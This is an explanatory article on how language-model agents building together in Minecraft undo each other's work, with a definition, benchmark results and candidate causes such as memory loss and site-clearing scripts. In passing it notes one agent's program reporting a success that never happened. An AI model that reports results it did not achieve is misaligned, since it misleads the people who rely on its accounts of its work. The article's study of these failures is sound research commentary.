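# Cooperation failures in multi-agent construction: how agents undo each other's work

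## What does it mean for one agent to undo another's work?

A team of AI agents was constructing a building in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and place cubic blocks. One agent laid a layer of stone, and the others removed all of it.

In the video on the project page for *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025), the foundation of a church disappears. White and colleagues give this as an example of something they often saw in the teams they tested. No agent in the team stood to gain from losing the foundation, so the usual explanation for people wrecking each other's work, that they want different things, doesn't obviously apply. Before asking why it happens, it helps to define undoing, since much of what looks like destruction on a building site is repair or clearing up.

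### Agents with bodies in a shared space

An embodied agent acts through a body, real or simulated, in a space that its actions change. Examples include a bricklaying robot and a Minecraft character controlled by a program. When such agents share an environment, each changes the situation for the others, whether or not it means to. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, in *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, note more generally that systems pursuing their own goals in a shared environment can interfere with each other indirectly and in ways no one anticipated.

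A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs software to connect it to the character it controls. In MINDcraft, the platform that White and colleagues built for Minecraft, the model chooses from 47 commands. One command hands four oak logs to a named player, and the software finds the player, walks over and drops the logs. For anything the commands don't cover, the model can write a program in JavaScript. The four agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), all running on a Google model, relied on programs throughout. They wrote short scripts such as "walk to these coordinates and mine all the iron ore nearby". An open-source library called Mineflayer executed each script, and the agent received text giving the character's position, health and inventory, whatever the script had found, or an error message.

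Neither arrangement gives an agent a full view of what its teammates see and do, which is called partial observability. A MINDcraft agent learns most facts, such as which blocks are nearby or what it is carrying, only by asking. Mineflayer lists the surrounding blocks exactly, even those behind solid rock, but the list goes out of date. In the run by Faldor and colleagues, each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The model spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. Messages from teammates appeared in the output of an agent's next program, so a warning could arrive after the digging had started.

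Agents also divide large goals into subgoals, which are conditions they pursue as parts of, or steps towards, the larger goal. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated agents household tasks with two to seven subgoals each. In construction, the subgoals usually come from a blueprint, a list of which block belongs at which coordinates. White and colleagues distributed materials and tools so that no agent could complete the blueprint alone. For example, one agent might be able to work stone and another wood. Teammates with the same final goal therefore started with different things to do.

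### A definition

One agent undoes another's work when all of the following hold:

1. Agent *i* makes a condition *p* true.
2. The team still needs *p*.
3. Agent *j*, a different agent, makes *p* false.

A condition is a statement about the world that is true at some times and false at others, such as "There is terracotta at x = 155, y = −59, z = −168", which comes from one of the blueprints that White and colleagues used. The team needs a condition if the finished goal includes it or a remaining step depends on it. Agent *j* undoes agent *i*'s work when *i* makes a condition *p* true at *t*₁, *j* makes it false at a later time *t*₂, and the goal or a remaining step requires it at a still later time *t*₃. This is still undoing if somebody restores *p* between *t*₂ and *t*₃, and the loss is then the labour of removing and replacing the block.

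Whether the team needs *p* doesn't depend on what either agent believes, but it can depend on the team's plan. The blueprint determines which blocks the finished building needs. A ramp, however, is necessary only if someone is still going to climb it, so until the team decides how to reach the roof, it hasn't settled whether it needs the ramp.

The condition about need separates this definition from an older one in planning theory, the branch of AI that studies how to choose and order actions. In *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (2007), Clement, Durfee and Barrett formalised how the plans of several agents interact. They say an action "undoes" an effect of another action if it is the first to make that effect false afterwards, whether or not anyone still wanted the effect. Their running example is a factory in which one step produces a part G and a later step uses up G to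 make a product H. Using up G undoes the condition "G is available", but nothing has gone wrong, because G was meant for making H.

Clement and colleagues have a separate word, "clobbers", for an action that makes a condition false and leaves it false when another action requires it. That is closer to the harm in the church video. It is also broader in one respect, since an agent can clobber a condition that held from the start and that no teammate worked to bring about. The definition used here requires both a teammate's labour and a continuing need. (Planners call a step that could destroy a condition between its achievement and its use a "threat".)

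Undoing is an event within a task, and a team can still finish the task when it happens often. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) distinguishes collaboration, the joint pursuit of a task, from coordination, the way agents manage the dependencies between their actions. Success rates measure collaboration, so a team that tears down a wall, rebuilds it and completes the house before time runs out counts as a full success despite its poor coordination.

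### Five cases that test the definition

Removing a misplaced block doesn't count as undoing another agent's work. If *i* puts stone where the blueprint calls for terracotta and *j* digs it out, *j* has removed something the team never needed there. But if the stone was correct and *j* misread the blueprint, removing it does count, even if *j* meant to help. When a log shows agents removing each other's blocks, researchers therefore need to compare the removals with the blueprint to tell repairs from damage.

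**Removing used scaffolding.** Scaffolding means blocks that agents place only to reach other places and intend to remove afterwards. The agents of Faldor and colleagues needed to destroy ten crystals on top of tall pillars, and they worked out how to stack dirt beside a pillar, climb it, hit the crystal and dig their way back down. A teammate who removed the dirt while an agent was still climbing would undo that agent's work, but removing it after the crystal was gone would undo nothing. A building's blueprint doesn't include the dirt, so a researcher who relied on the blueprint alone would wrongly record the early removal as a correction.

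Two agents who each build the same wall waste time and stone, but neither undoes the other's work, because nothing that was true has become false. This duplication is a form of interference, which covers any way in which one agent's actions make a teammate's work harder. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025) found a similar kind of waste in a simulated rescue mission, where one agent often followed the other around instead of going to a different victim. The extra wall would undo a teammate's work if it stood on ground the teammate had cleared for something else.

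An agent that stands in a doorway obstructs its teammates but doesn't undo their work, because the opening they left in the wall is still there when the agent moves. Filling the opening with stone would undo it. Some published measures of "conflict" mostly concern the milder kind of interference. Liu and colleagues, for example, report a conflict action rate, the share of actions in which agents collide over something, such as by grabbing or opening the same object. A team could score badly on that measure without any agent having destroyed anything. Taking the last of a scarce ingredient is also interference rather than undoing, unless a teammate had already fetched it.

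**Deliberate sabotage** counts as undoing another's work. If *j* removes the foundation because it wants the church to fail, its action meets every part of the definition. The definition leaves out intention, which is practical because a researcher can usually see which blocks moved but can rarely be sure why. A rival from outside the team who wrecks the building does the same damage as a saboteur on the team, but this isn't a failure of cooperation because the rival was never cooperating.

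### Three causes that look the same on film

A video of a stone floor disappearing is compatible with at least three explanations.

The agent may not have known that its teammate had laid a floor, or it may have known there was stone at those coordinates but not what the stone was for. Better perception wouldn't fix the second problem, because a list of nearby blocks gives their types and positions but not the reasons they were placed. White and colleagues associate the undoing they saw with memory, reporting more of it when longer tasks gave each agent more to keep track of.

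The agents may instead have had incompatible subgoals under one shared goal. For example, *i* might be laying the stone floor while *j* needs twenty blocks of stone for the walls. *j* might then dig up the floor because it is the nearest stone. Both subgoals are part of building the same church, and *j* may know that *i* laid the floor. Digging up the floor this way is plausible in MINDcraft, which has a command that collects the nearest blocks of a chosen type.

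Or the agents may have had different final goals. *j* might have wanted a different building on the site, or the stone for its own project.

One way to tell these causes apart is to imagine giving *j* complete information about what *i* has built and why. If ignorance was the cause, *j* stops digging. If the subgoals were incompatible, the information helps only if the agents then change the plan, for example by quarrying stone elsewhere. If the final goals differ, *j* may keep digging and use the information to find good stone.

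*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes "miscoordination" from "conflict", which fits these causes fairly well. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same objective, meaning identical preferences over outcomes. Two athletes who win or lose a gold medal as a team meet this condition, but two who compete for the same medal don't. Conflict is a failure among agents whose objectives only partly overlap, where a failure is any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off.

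Ignorance and incompatible subgoals both produce miscoordination if the agents share the final goal. Different final goals can produce conflict, as when two agents fight over the stone until neither has a building. But one agent can also undo another's work without conflict in this sense. If *j* has a real use for the stone and no other stone is available, every alternative to removing it might leave *j* worse off. Pure sabotage also falls outside the scheme, because Hammond and colleagues leave out cases where cooperation would be desirable but the agents' interests are completely opposed, since one agent can then gain only at another's expense.

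Competent agents that share a goal can still fail, as a small driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each rule was sensible on its own, but the two were incompatible. Subgoals on a building site can conflict in the same way.

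The classification affects what to expect from better AI. Hammond and colleagues think we can reasonably expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but that greater capability may make conflict worse. The Minecraft run by Faldor and colleagues is some evidence that miscoordination will ease. The agents kept one plan going for 27 hours, beat the game's final boss, and recovered items that teammates had dropped on dying. It was a single run, though, and the task probably gave the agents few chances to undo each other's progress, since the crystals destroyed in the boss fight tend to stay destroyed. In construction, an agent can remove almost any block from a wall with one blow.

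Real cases are harder to classify than imaginary ones, partly because agents given the same instruction may not act on the same preferences. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue and lost nothing by passing on information, but some still withheld or delayed it. Under identical conditions, some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance and others stayed below 20%. It isn't obvious whether to call the withholding a difference in goals or a failure to understand the job.

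An agent can also undo another's work through plain incompetence, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a risk factor that can operate whatever the agents' objectives are. In the run by Faldor and colleagues, 22% of the programs ended in an error, and one agent's program reported a success that had not happened. An agent with a bug in its digging script could remove a floor that it knew about, did not need as raw material, and wanted to keep.

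## What happened when language-model agents built together in Minecraft?

White and colleagues set out to measure how well language models collaborate, and observed the undone floors incidentally. Their benchmark, MineCollab, runs on the MINDcraft platform and has three kinds of task. In cooking tasks, a team prepares a set of dishes; in crafting tasks, it makes an item such as a bookshelf from ingredients that different agents hold; and in construction tasks, it builds from a blueprint. Construction gives agents the most existing work to undo, but White and colleagues ran their main experiments on teamwork in cooking and crafting, which limits what we can learn from them about undoing.

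### The building site

A program generates the blueprints and varies their materials, rooms, windows and carpets. Each feature has three levels of complexity, numbered 0 to 2, so a building at room level 1 doesn't necessarily have one room. Users can also load blueprints from the internet, such as a pyramid or the Eiffel Tower, but White and colleagues mostly tested on generated buildings because they could control the difficulty.

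By default, two agents work on flat land. Both have the blueprint, but the benchmark divides the materials and tools between them, so neither can finish alone. They have ten minutes, plus five more for each level of room complexity, so a team gets 20 minutes for a building at the highest level. The test set contains 30 buildings.

An agent can ask which blocks are still missing from a given level of the building. In one transcript that White and colleagues published, the reply lists more than two dozen blocks with their coordinates, including stone, terracotta, doors and coloured carpets. The agent walks to the first position and places one block of terracotta. It then tries to ask its teammate, Andy, whether he needs help. Andy asks what the agent has in its inventory, the agent answers, and Andy asks the same question again. Neither mentions which part of the house it is working on. White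 and colleagues took this transcript from a set of high-scoring runs they had selected as training data.

The platform also restricts how agents can talk. A conversation can include only two agents at a time, so an agent on a larger team can't warn everyone at once. The software slows a conversation while one of the two is acting and pauses it while both are, so two agents who are both placing or digging up blocks can't warn each other until one of them stops.

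### How much the teams built

The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.36 on construction, where 1 means a complete building. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.31, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 0.19. These results are from April 2025, and later models have far surpassed the ones tested. The table gives the scores as percentages, broken down by material and room complexity.

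| Model | Overall | Materials, level 0 | Materials, level 1 | Materials, level 2 | Rooms, level 0 | Rooms, level 1 | Rooms, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 36.9 | 33.9 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 36.2 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o and Llama did roughly seven to ten percentage points worse on the most complex buildings than on the simplest, while Claude did about equally well on both. I wouldn't read much into the smaller differences, such as Claude's dip at the middle room level, because 30 buildings spread evenly over three levels would leave only ten at each, and the breakdown has no margins of error.

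Agents may score lower on complex buildings because they undo each other's work, but there are simpler possible explanations. A building with more materials gives an agent more chances to use the wrong one. More rooms can mean upper floors, and White and colleagues point out that agents will struggle to reach these if they fail to build a proper staircase.

White and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on examples from the larger Llama's runs. Its construction score rose from zero to 0.20, matching the larger model's. They selected the construction examples by final score, keeping the top quarter of runs. A run in which one agent tore up a floor and another relaid it could therefore have been among them.

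### The evidence that agents undid each other's work

After looking more closely at the agents' behavior, White and colleagues reported that the agents "often undo work that has been done before". They watched many runs, and there is no reason to doubt their observation. But they didn't publish a rate, so "often" could mean a tenth of the runs or most of them.

The wording also covers more than agents undoing each other's work. For example, it includes an agent digging up a wall it forgot it had built. Some of the removals may also have been repairs, since White and colleagues don't describe checking removed blocks against the blueprint.

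The only public examples are one or two videos. An appendix to the paper links to a recording of the stone layer, and the project site of White and colleagues has one of the church foundation. The descriptions are so similar that they may refer to the same incident.

Both descriptions also refer to the destroyers in the plural, which implies a team of at least three agents. The default construction team had two, and White and colleagues didn't test larger construction teams with the closed models (Claude and GPT-4o) because they couldn't afford the fees. So the best-known case of agents undoing each other's work probably didn't come from the runs that produced the Claude and GPT-4o scores.

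White and colleagues associate agents' undoing of each other's work with memory. A MINDcraft agent keeps a short summary of what has happened and updates it every 15 steps. Construction runs averaged 111.5 steps, compared with 29.7 for cooking and 19.2 for crafting. An agent would therefore rewrite its summary about seven times in an average construction run, and any rewrite could omit that a teammate had laid the floor.

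In crafting, removing the summaries cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 36% to 12%. Nobody seems to have repeated that test in construction while counting how many blocks the agents removed. Claude's scores also don't quite fit the memory explanation. If more complex buildings made agents forget more, and forgetting made them undo enough work to lower their scores, Claude should have done worse on those buildings, but it didn't. It may have forgotten less than the other models, or undoing may have accounted for only a small part of what any of the teams failed to build.

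### Larger teams in the kitchen and the workshop

As teams grew from two agents to five, their success rate fell from as much as 90% to less than 30%. White and colleagues had expected that larger teams would, in theory, do better, because the tasks allow agents to work in parallel. They measured this fall only in cooking and crafting tasks.

They attribute it to the growing burden of coordination. Two agents might both make the rabbit stew, try to use the same furnace at the same time, or need the only milk available for a cake. In these cases the agents interfere with each other, but neither undoes the other's work.

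Some of the worst problems came from confusion about which agent had which items. In one run with three agents, Andy needed sugar cane for a cake. Bob had collected it, but Andy asked Jill, who thought Andy already had it. Andy then went looking for more and found none, and the team scored zero.

Longer menus may also explain part of the fall. A cooking team succeeds only if it makes every dish, and in the published examples the larger teams tend to have more dishes to make. Suppose two agents have a 90% chance of completing two dishes. If the dishes are independent and equally hard, each has about a 95% chance of success, and a menu of five would succeed about 77% of the time. That is still far above 30%, so longer menus alone probably don't explain the result, but we shouldn't attribute the whole drop to agents getting in each other's way.

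One of the crafting failures does look like undoing. Two agents, Andy and Jill, were trying to make a golden carrot, which requires gold, and nine gold nuggets make one ingot. Andy gave Jill some nuggets to help her craft. Jill thanked him and handed three back so that both would "have some". Andy had put the nuggets where the team needed them, and Jill split them up again. She knew they had come from Andy, and her message reads like an attempt to be fair.

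It isn't clear how larger teams would perform at construction. More agents could lay more blocks in the time available, but they could also remove more of each other's blocks.

### Was communication the bottleneck?

White and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to collaboration is communicating efficiently in natural language. They base this on a drop in performance when agents have to explain detailed plans to each other. They put the drop at "as much as 15%" in the abstract but "over 15%" in the body of the paper. The abstract of a later, retitled version, *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, gives it as "up to" 15%.

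To test this in crafting, they gave only some of the agents the instructions for making the item. In cooking, they used a variant called Hell's Kitchen, in which one agent has the recipe for a dish that its teammate must make. In both tasks, the agents had to share the steps or work without them.

The detailed results are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. When White and colleagues hid the crafting plan from one or more agents, Claude's success rate fell from 86% to 73% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 27%, but Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at about 36%. In cooking, Claude's rate fell from 92% with no recipes hidden to 67% when both agents lacked recipes they needed, while GPT-4o's rose from 58% to 83%. The percentages in the hardest condition are consistent with only six tasks, so GPT-4o's 83% probably means five successes out of six, and one more or one fewer success would change it by 17 points.

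A more basic problem with applying this result to the stone floor is that every agent in a construction task already has the blueprint, so there is no hidden plan to explain. The agents need to tell each other who is building which part and what is already finished. They may well have been bad at that too, and the exchange with Andy about inventories gives some reason to think so, but hiding recipes doesn't test it.

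### What the construction score leaves out

White and colleagues describe the construction score in two ways. In the main text, they base it on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the finished building into the blueprint. In an appendix, they describe it as the percentage of the blueprint's blocks that the agents have filled in. The project's documentation, *MineCollab & Running tasks*, uses the edit-distance description.

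The two measures differ when agents put blocks where none belong. Suppose a blueprint has 100 blocks, and a team places 36 of them correctly but also leaves 20 stray blocks. The team has filled in 36% of the blueprint regardless of the strays, but an edit distance covering the whole site would also count the 20 removals needed to clear them. Neither description comes with a formula, so it's hard to be sure which measure a score of 0.36 represents.

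For undoing, though, the choice of measure matters less, because both measures depend only on the state of the building. A block that an agent removed counts the same as one that nobody placed, so a team that lays 36 correct blocks and stops gets the same score as one that lays 60, digs up 40 and replaces 16. The agents have a similar problem when they ask which blocks are missing, because the list doesn't distinguish a hole in a finished floor from a part of the floor that nobody has started.

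Recovering this information from new runs would take some extra work. The evaluation script saves a memory file for each agent, but according to the documentation, the file contains only the last 15 messages before the task ended. It would usually include no record of a floor that disappeared halfway through.

Action logs from the same platform can provide a better record. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *MineCEraft*, gave building tasks to single MINDcraft agents and used these logs to reconstruct the order in which they placed and removed blocks. With logs from a team, a researcher could find who placed each removed block, who removed it, and whether the blueprint required it, and so count how often agents undid each other's work.

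### Later results

I haven't found a MineCollab construction score for any model released in 2026, and the project's leaderboard still listed only the original models in December 2025. This is a serious gap because language models have improved so much since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The closest results come from studies that changed the agent's design or the task.

Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, kept GPT-4o as the planner but added a separately trained controller. The controller turns an instruction from GPT-4o, such as "mine stone blocks", into a rapid sequence of small movements while GPT-4o continues to plan and exchange messages with the other agents. These agents scored 70.2 out of 100 across the three kinds of MineCollab task, compared with 50.2 when GPT-4o chose the small movements itself and 40.0 when the controller had no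 instructions from a language model.

GPT-4o was the planner both with and without the controller, so the 20-point gain suggests that much of the failure came from carrying out plans rather than agreeing on them. But Tang and colleagues don't give a separate figure for construction, so we can't tell whether construction improved or only cooking and crafting did.

The new study and the original were probably run under different conditions, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. GPT-4o reached 50.2 in the new study even without the controller, but its average over the three kinds of task on the original project's leaderboard was only 29. The new study lists the original result as 49.0, which matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on that leaderboard.

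Lee and colleagues tested newer models than Tang and colleagues did, but with one agent at a time. They wrote 723 building instructions in ordinary language, such as a request for a stone arch bridge, and counted a building as correct only if it met every requirement they checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 26.6% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 38.3% and GPT-5 mini on 39.6%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering succeeded on about 90% of a smaller sample.

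A lone agent has no teammates to destroy its work, so these failures must have other causes. Lee and colleagues had agents work out the design themselves, whereas a MineCollab blueprint gives the coordinates of every block, so the tasks aren't equivalent. Still, the results make it risky to blame low construction scores on poor cooperation. White and colleagues didn't report how much of a MineCollab building one agent completes when given all the materials and tools, so a team score of 0.36 could reflect either two competent builders who keep getting in each other's way or two poor builders who cooperate quite well.

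Other work has moved away from fixed blueprints. Hirota and Higashinaka (2025), in *Investigating Feasibility of Large Language Model Agent Collaboration in Minecraft*, had two language-model agents create a garden together and compared their collaboration with that of human pairs. The agents produced reasonably good gardens and were willing to make suggestions and argue for their opinions. Undoing would be harder to count in a creative task like this, because whether the team still needs a flower bed depends on what the agents most recently agreed.

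MineCollab's main code has changed significantly since the paper, according to its documentation, and a separate copy is available for reproducing the original results. If a current model scores higher on the main version than the models in the paper did, the improvement might come partly from changes to the software around the model.

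## Why would an agent remove a block that its own team needs?

White and colleagues published a video of the stone layer disappearing, but they didn't trace what led the agents to remove it. One possible cause is that the agents worked on the parts of their goal one at a time. Planning researchers found in the 1970s that a program working this way can undo its own finished work, even when its goal is consistent.

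### Three blocks on a table

The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after computer scientist Gerald Sussman. There are three toy blocks. C sits on A, and B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move only one block at a time, and it can't move a block or put anything on it while another block is on top.

Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. A planner that finishes one subgoal before looking at the next doesn't find this solution. If it starts with "A on B", it does the following:

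1. It moves C to the table, which frees A.
2. It puts A onto B. The first subgoal is now true.
3. It needs to move B, but A is on top, so it puts A back on the table. The first subgoal is false again.
4. It puts B onto C.
5. It puts A onto B for the second time.

Starting with "B on C" is worse, taking seven moves in total. The planner puts B on C while C is still on A, which buries A, the block it needs next. It then takes off B, takes off C and puts A on B. This is the same position as after move 2 above, with three moves still to go.

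A single planner at least recovers, because it has both subgoals on its list, but two agents with one subgoal each may not. Suppose agent 1 has to put A on B, agent 2 has to put B on C, and they take turns, each making the next move its own subgoal requires.

If agent 1 goes first, the agents find the shortest solution without communicating. Agent 1 moves C to the table, agent 2 puts B onto C, and agent 1 puts A onto B.

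If agent 2 goes first, it puts B onto C. Agent 1 needs A, which is now at the bottom of the pile, so it takes B off. Agent 2 puts B back, agent 1 takes it off again, and they repeat this forever. They also get stuck if agent 1 goes first and makes two moves before agent 2 is ready, because agent 1 can then put A onto B. Agent 2 takes A off to free B, and agent 1 puts it back.

The two subgoals are compatible, and neither agent is mistaken about where the blocks are. The perfect run differs from the endless ones only in timing, so the same pair of agents could look competent in one video and seem to sabotage each other in another.

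It can also be hard to tell which agent made the mistake. When agent 2 takes A off B, it undoes agent 1's work, because the finished tower needs A on B. But once A is on B and C is on the table, the agents can't complete the tower without lifting A off again. Agent 1 made the error by placing A too early, but a researcher who counts removals in a log would blame agent 2.

### Causal links and threats

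Later planners avoided the anomaly by recording why each step was in the plan. A causal link records that a step S₁ makes a condition *p* true for a later step S₂ that needs it. A step S₃ is a threat to the link if it makes *p* false and the plan so far allows S₃ to happen between S₁ and S₂. By convention, the start of the task counts as a step that makes all the initial facts true, and the end counts as a step that needs everything in the goal.

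A planner can remove a threat by changing the order in one of two ways:

- **Promotion** puts S₃ after S₂, when the plan no longer needs *p* for that link.
- **Demotion** puts S₃ before S₁, which then makes *p* true anyway.

This is enough to solve the block puzzle. C can be moved to the table only if nothing is on top of it, which is true at the start. Putting B onto C would make this false, so that step is a threat. The planner can't use demotion because nothing comes before the start, so it uses promotion and puts B onto C after moving C. Similarly, B can be moved only if nothing is on top of it, so the planner puts A onto B after moving B. The plan is now to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

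On a building site, the available repairs depend on what the block is for. The finished building needs every block in the blueprint, so the link for a correctly placed floor block lasts until the end of the task. Promotion is never possible for that block, because it would mean digging up the floor after the task is over. Demotion works if the digging is meant to clear the ground, because an agent can do that before anyone lays the floor. It doesn't work if the agent wants stone from the floor, because the stone isn't there until the floor is laid. The agent then has to drop that step and find stone elsewhere. Promotion is the natural repair for dirt scaffolding, because the link ends with the last climb and the team can remove the dirt after that.

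All of this assumes that one planner can see the whole plan. Suppose agent 1 in the block puzzle plans to move C to the table and then A onto B, while agent 2 plans to put B onto C. Agent 1 checks its plan and finds no threats, because its first move frees A for its second. Agent 2's plan has only one step, so nothing else in it can threaten that step. Each plan is valid on its own, and the threats appear only when the two are compared. Unless the team has a coordinator, a single agent that makes the decisions for everyone, no agent may be responsible for comparing them.

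An agent that knows about a teammate's step must still know when that step is done. Agent 1 can wait until B is on C only if it can see the blocks or agent 2 tells it. Language-model agents also often have no complete plan to share. A MINDcraft agent typically chooses a command, reads the result and then chooses another, so a command that will destroy a floor three minutes later may not be in any agent's plan yet.

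### Walking through walls

Some of the ways in which a Minecraft agent could remove a teammate's block don't require the language model to decide to remove anything.

The placing command that White and colleagues list works only at the agent's current position, so the agent first has to walk to where the block should go. Such characters move using a path-finder, which is software that computes a route to a destination. Mineflayer has a plugin for this called *Mineflayer-pathfinder*. According to its documentation, routes can involve breaking and placing blocks. Breaking is on by default, and each broken block adds a penalty of 1 to the route.

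Suppose a character stands at the middle of a wall 12 blocks long and must place its next block just on the other side. Walking around takes about a dozen extra steps. Going straight through means breaking two blocks, because a character is two blocks tall. If each step has a weight of about 1, the path-finder will route the character through the wall, even if the weight for breaking stone is a few times the default.

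Finished rooms may be especially vulnerable. The path-finder's "canOpenDoors" setting is off by default, and the documentation describes it as a feature for fence gates and calls it unreliable. If a room's doors are shut, the easiest way in could be to break through the wall.

The plugin does let a programmer list types of block that the path-finder must not break, or forbid breaking in a particular area. White and colleagues don't report whether they used these settings. So the path-finder can dig through walls, but it is only a possible cause of damage in MineCollab. It also doesn't fit the best-known case very well, because a character walking through a building leaves holes about its own size, whereas the agents in the video removed the whole layer of stone.

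### The nearest stone

An agent collecting materials could do more damage. MINDcraft's command for collecting the nearest blocks takes only a block type and a number, which don't distinguish natural stone from a teammate's wall. The introductory example for *mineflayer-collectblock*, a plugin that also collects blocks, similarly searches for a grass block within a distance of 64.

When an agent in MineCollab runs out of stone and tries to collect twenty more, the nearest stone may well be in the building its team is constructing. White and colleagues ran the construction tasks in a "superflat" world, and the standard version of such a world has only grass, dirt and bedrock in the ground, so the agent has few other places to get stone.

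Digging up the floor wouldn't give the agent the stone it needed. In Minecraft, digging stone with an ordinary pickaxe produces cobblestone, a different type of block. An agent would have to smelt the cobblestone in a furnace before putting it back in the building as stone.

The published construction transcript contains at most a hint of this. The agent is carrying a diamond pickaxe, 49 blocks of stone and one block of cobblestone, although its list of missing blocks includes no cobblestone. It may have dug up a stone block that someone had placed. But the cobblestone could have been part of its starting materials, and even if the agent did dig up a block, that block might have been in the wrong place.

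Some systems also collect materials automatically. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of skills that works out what each item requires. For a command to make diamond armour, the software first gets the wood, stone and iron for the necessary tools. A single agent took about five minutes on average to make an iron tool with these automatic steps, and never made one without them. On a building site, though, a command just to make a pickaxe could send the character to mine a teammate's wall.

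MINDcraft has automatic behaviours, called modes, that respond to the surroundings without waiting for the model. *mindcraft-ce Persona, Society, And Gameplay Research* (2026), a set of notes on the code of a MINDcraft offshoot, mentions one mode that frees a stuck character and another that picks up dropped items. The second could interfere by taking materials that a teammate had put down for someone else. The notes don't describe the first as breaking blocks.

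### Acting on old information

An agent looks at the world, thinks and then acts. If thinking takes *T*_plan and acting takes *T*_act, the agent's information is *T*_plan + *T*_act old by the end of the action, unless it looks again before then. Voyager, an early language-model agent for Minecraft, avoided part of this problem by pausing the game while the model was thinking. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't feasible in a team, because the other agents would have to stop as well.

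They also note that in many multi-agent systems, agents update the shared memory only after completing an action. Most of the delay before an update comes from acting, since they estimate that the model usually needs a few seconds to think, while a complex action can take several minutes.

In a run by Faldor and colleagues with a recent model, four agents wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, or about one program per agent every 2 minutes and 20 seconds. This suggests that a teammate's warning could easily go unread for a minute or two.

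A blueprint check can go out of date in the same way. Suppose there is stone where the blueprint calls for terracotta. Agents *i* and *j* both run the check and learn that they should place terracotta there. Agent *i* arrives first and replaces the stone with terracotta. Agent *j* arrives a minute later and digs out whatever it finds, which is now the correct block. If *j* has terracotta, it fills the gap and the team loses only a little time. But MineCollab divides the materials between the agents, so *j* may have none and leave a hole.

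This can happen only if *j* clears the position without looking at it first. If *j* tries to place a block in an occupied position, it wastes a walk but destroys nothing. In White and colleagues' published examples, the check lists blocks to place and never blocks to remove, so I expect most out-of-date entries to cause duplicated effort rather than undone work.

There is good evidence that delays matter in general. Li and colleagues had teams of agents fight each other, and agents that could break off an action when the situation changed had a clear advantage over agents that had to finish it. Their other tasks involved collecting materials and killing monsters, not building, so we can't tell from these experiments how often old information leads one agent to undo another's construction work.

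### Programs that clear the site

A MINDcraft agent is likely to write a program to build anything larger than a single block, because the command for placing a block comes with a warning not to use it for structures. Code writing is off by default for security reasons, according to the README of one copy of the project, *mindcraft*. It was probably on in the construction tests, since an example in the construction prompt uses it to place a door.

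A program can remove far more blocks than an agent would dig up one by one. Clearing the area is a natural first step in a building program, and a language model might include it by default. A loop that clears a space 10 blocks long, 10 wide and 4 high covers 400 positions. If a teammate has already laid a floor inside that space, the loop removes all of it.

This would explain the missing stone layer better than the path-finder does, because it accounts for the removal of a complete layer. But we don't know that it happened, since the video doesn't come with the agents' code.

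The prompt for writing these programs does little to prevent such removals. It contains the recent conversation, a summary of the model's memory, its inventory, instructions for the available functions, and a directive to be "maximally efficient", but no list of what teammates have built. The program could look up nearby blocks before clearing them, but only if the model includes that step.

In the run by Faldor and colleagues, a program that had exceeded its time limit could also keep running in the background after the agent had moved on. The agents wrote a counter that made leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their programs refer to it. Without something similar, a digging loop could keep removing blocks while the agent that started it tried to put them back.

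### Forgetting who built what

White and colleagues list no MINDcraft command that shows who placed a block or why it is there, so an agent has to rely on its memory and on what its teammates say.

The published summaries show that this memory can be wrong, although the examples come from cooking. In one successful run, Jill's summary recorded that she had a brown mushroom for a stew, but when she tried to make it, she lacked the ingredients. It worked once she had picked a brown mushroom. In the failed attempt to bake a cake, Andy's summary already contained the mix-up over the sugar cane and listed Jill as the one to ask.

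A mistake like Andy's leads an agent in a kitchen to ask the wrong teammate, but on a building site, an agent that has forgotten about Bob's floor may remove its stone to put something else there.

Memory has the most direct support, because White and colleagues saw more undoing when agents had more to remember. That doesn't establish memory as the cause, because longer tasks give agents more to remember but also involve more walking, more collecting and more programs. Each of the other causes would produce the same pattern.

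### Telling everyone

MINDcraft limits each conversation to two agents, so an agent in a team of four that has just finished a floor needs three conversations to tell everyone. A teammate may start digging before it hears the news. The teams that lost the stone layer and the church foundation probably had at least three agents, so the limit could have contributed, but there is no record of what the agents said to each other.

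When White and colleagues removed all communication from the crafting tasks, the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 36% to zero. This shows how much agents depend on talking when they have to hand over ingredients, but not whether they would tear down fewer walls if they could all talk at once.

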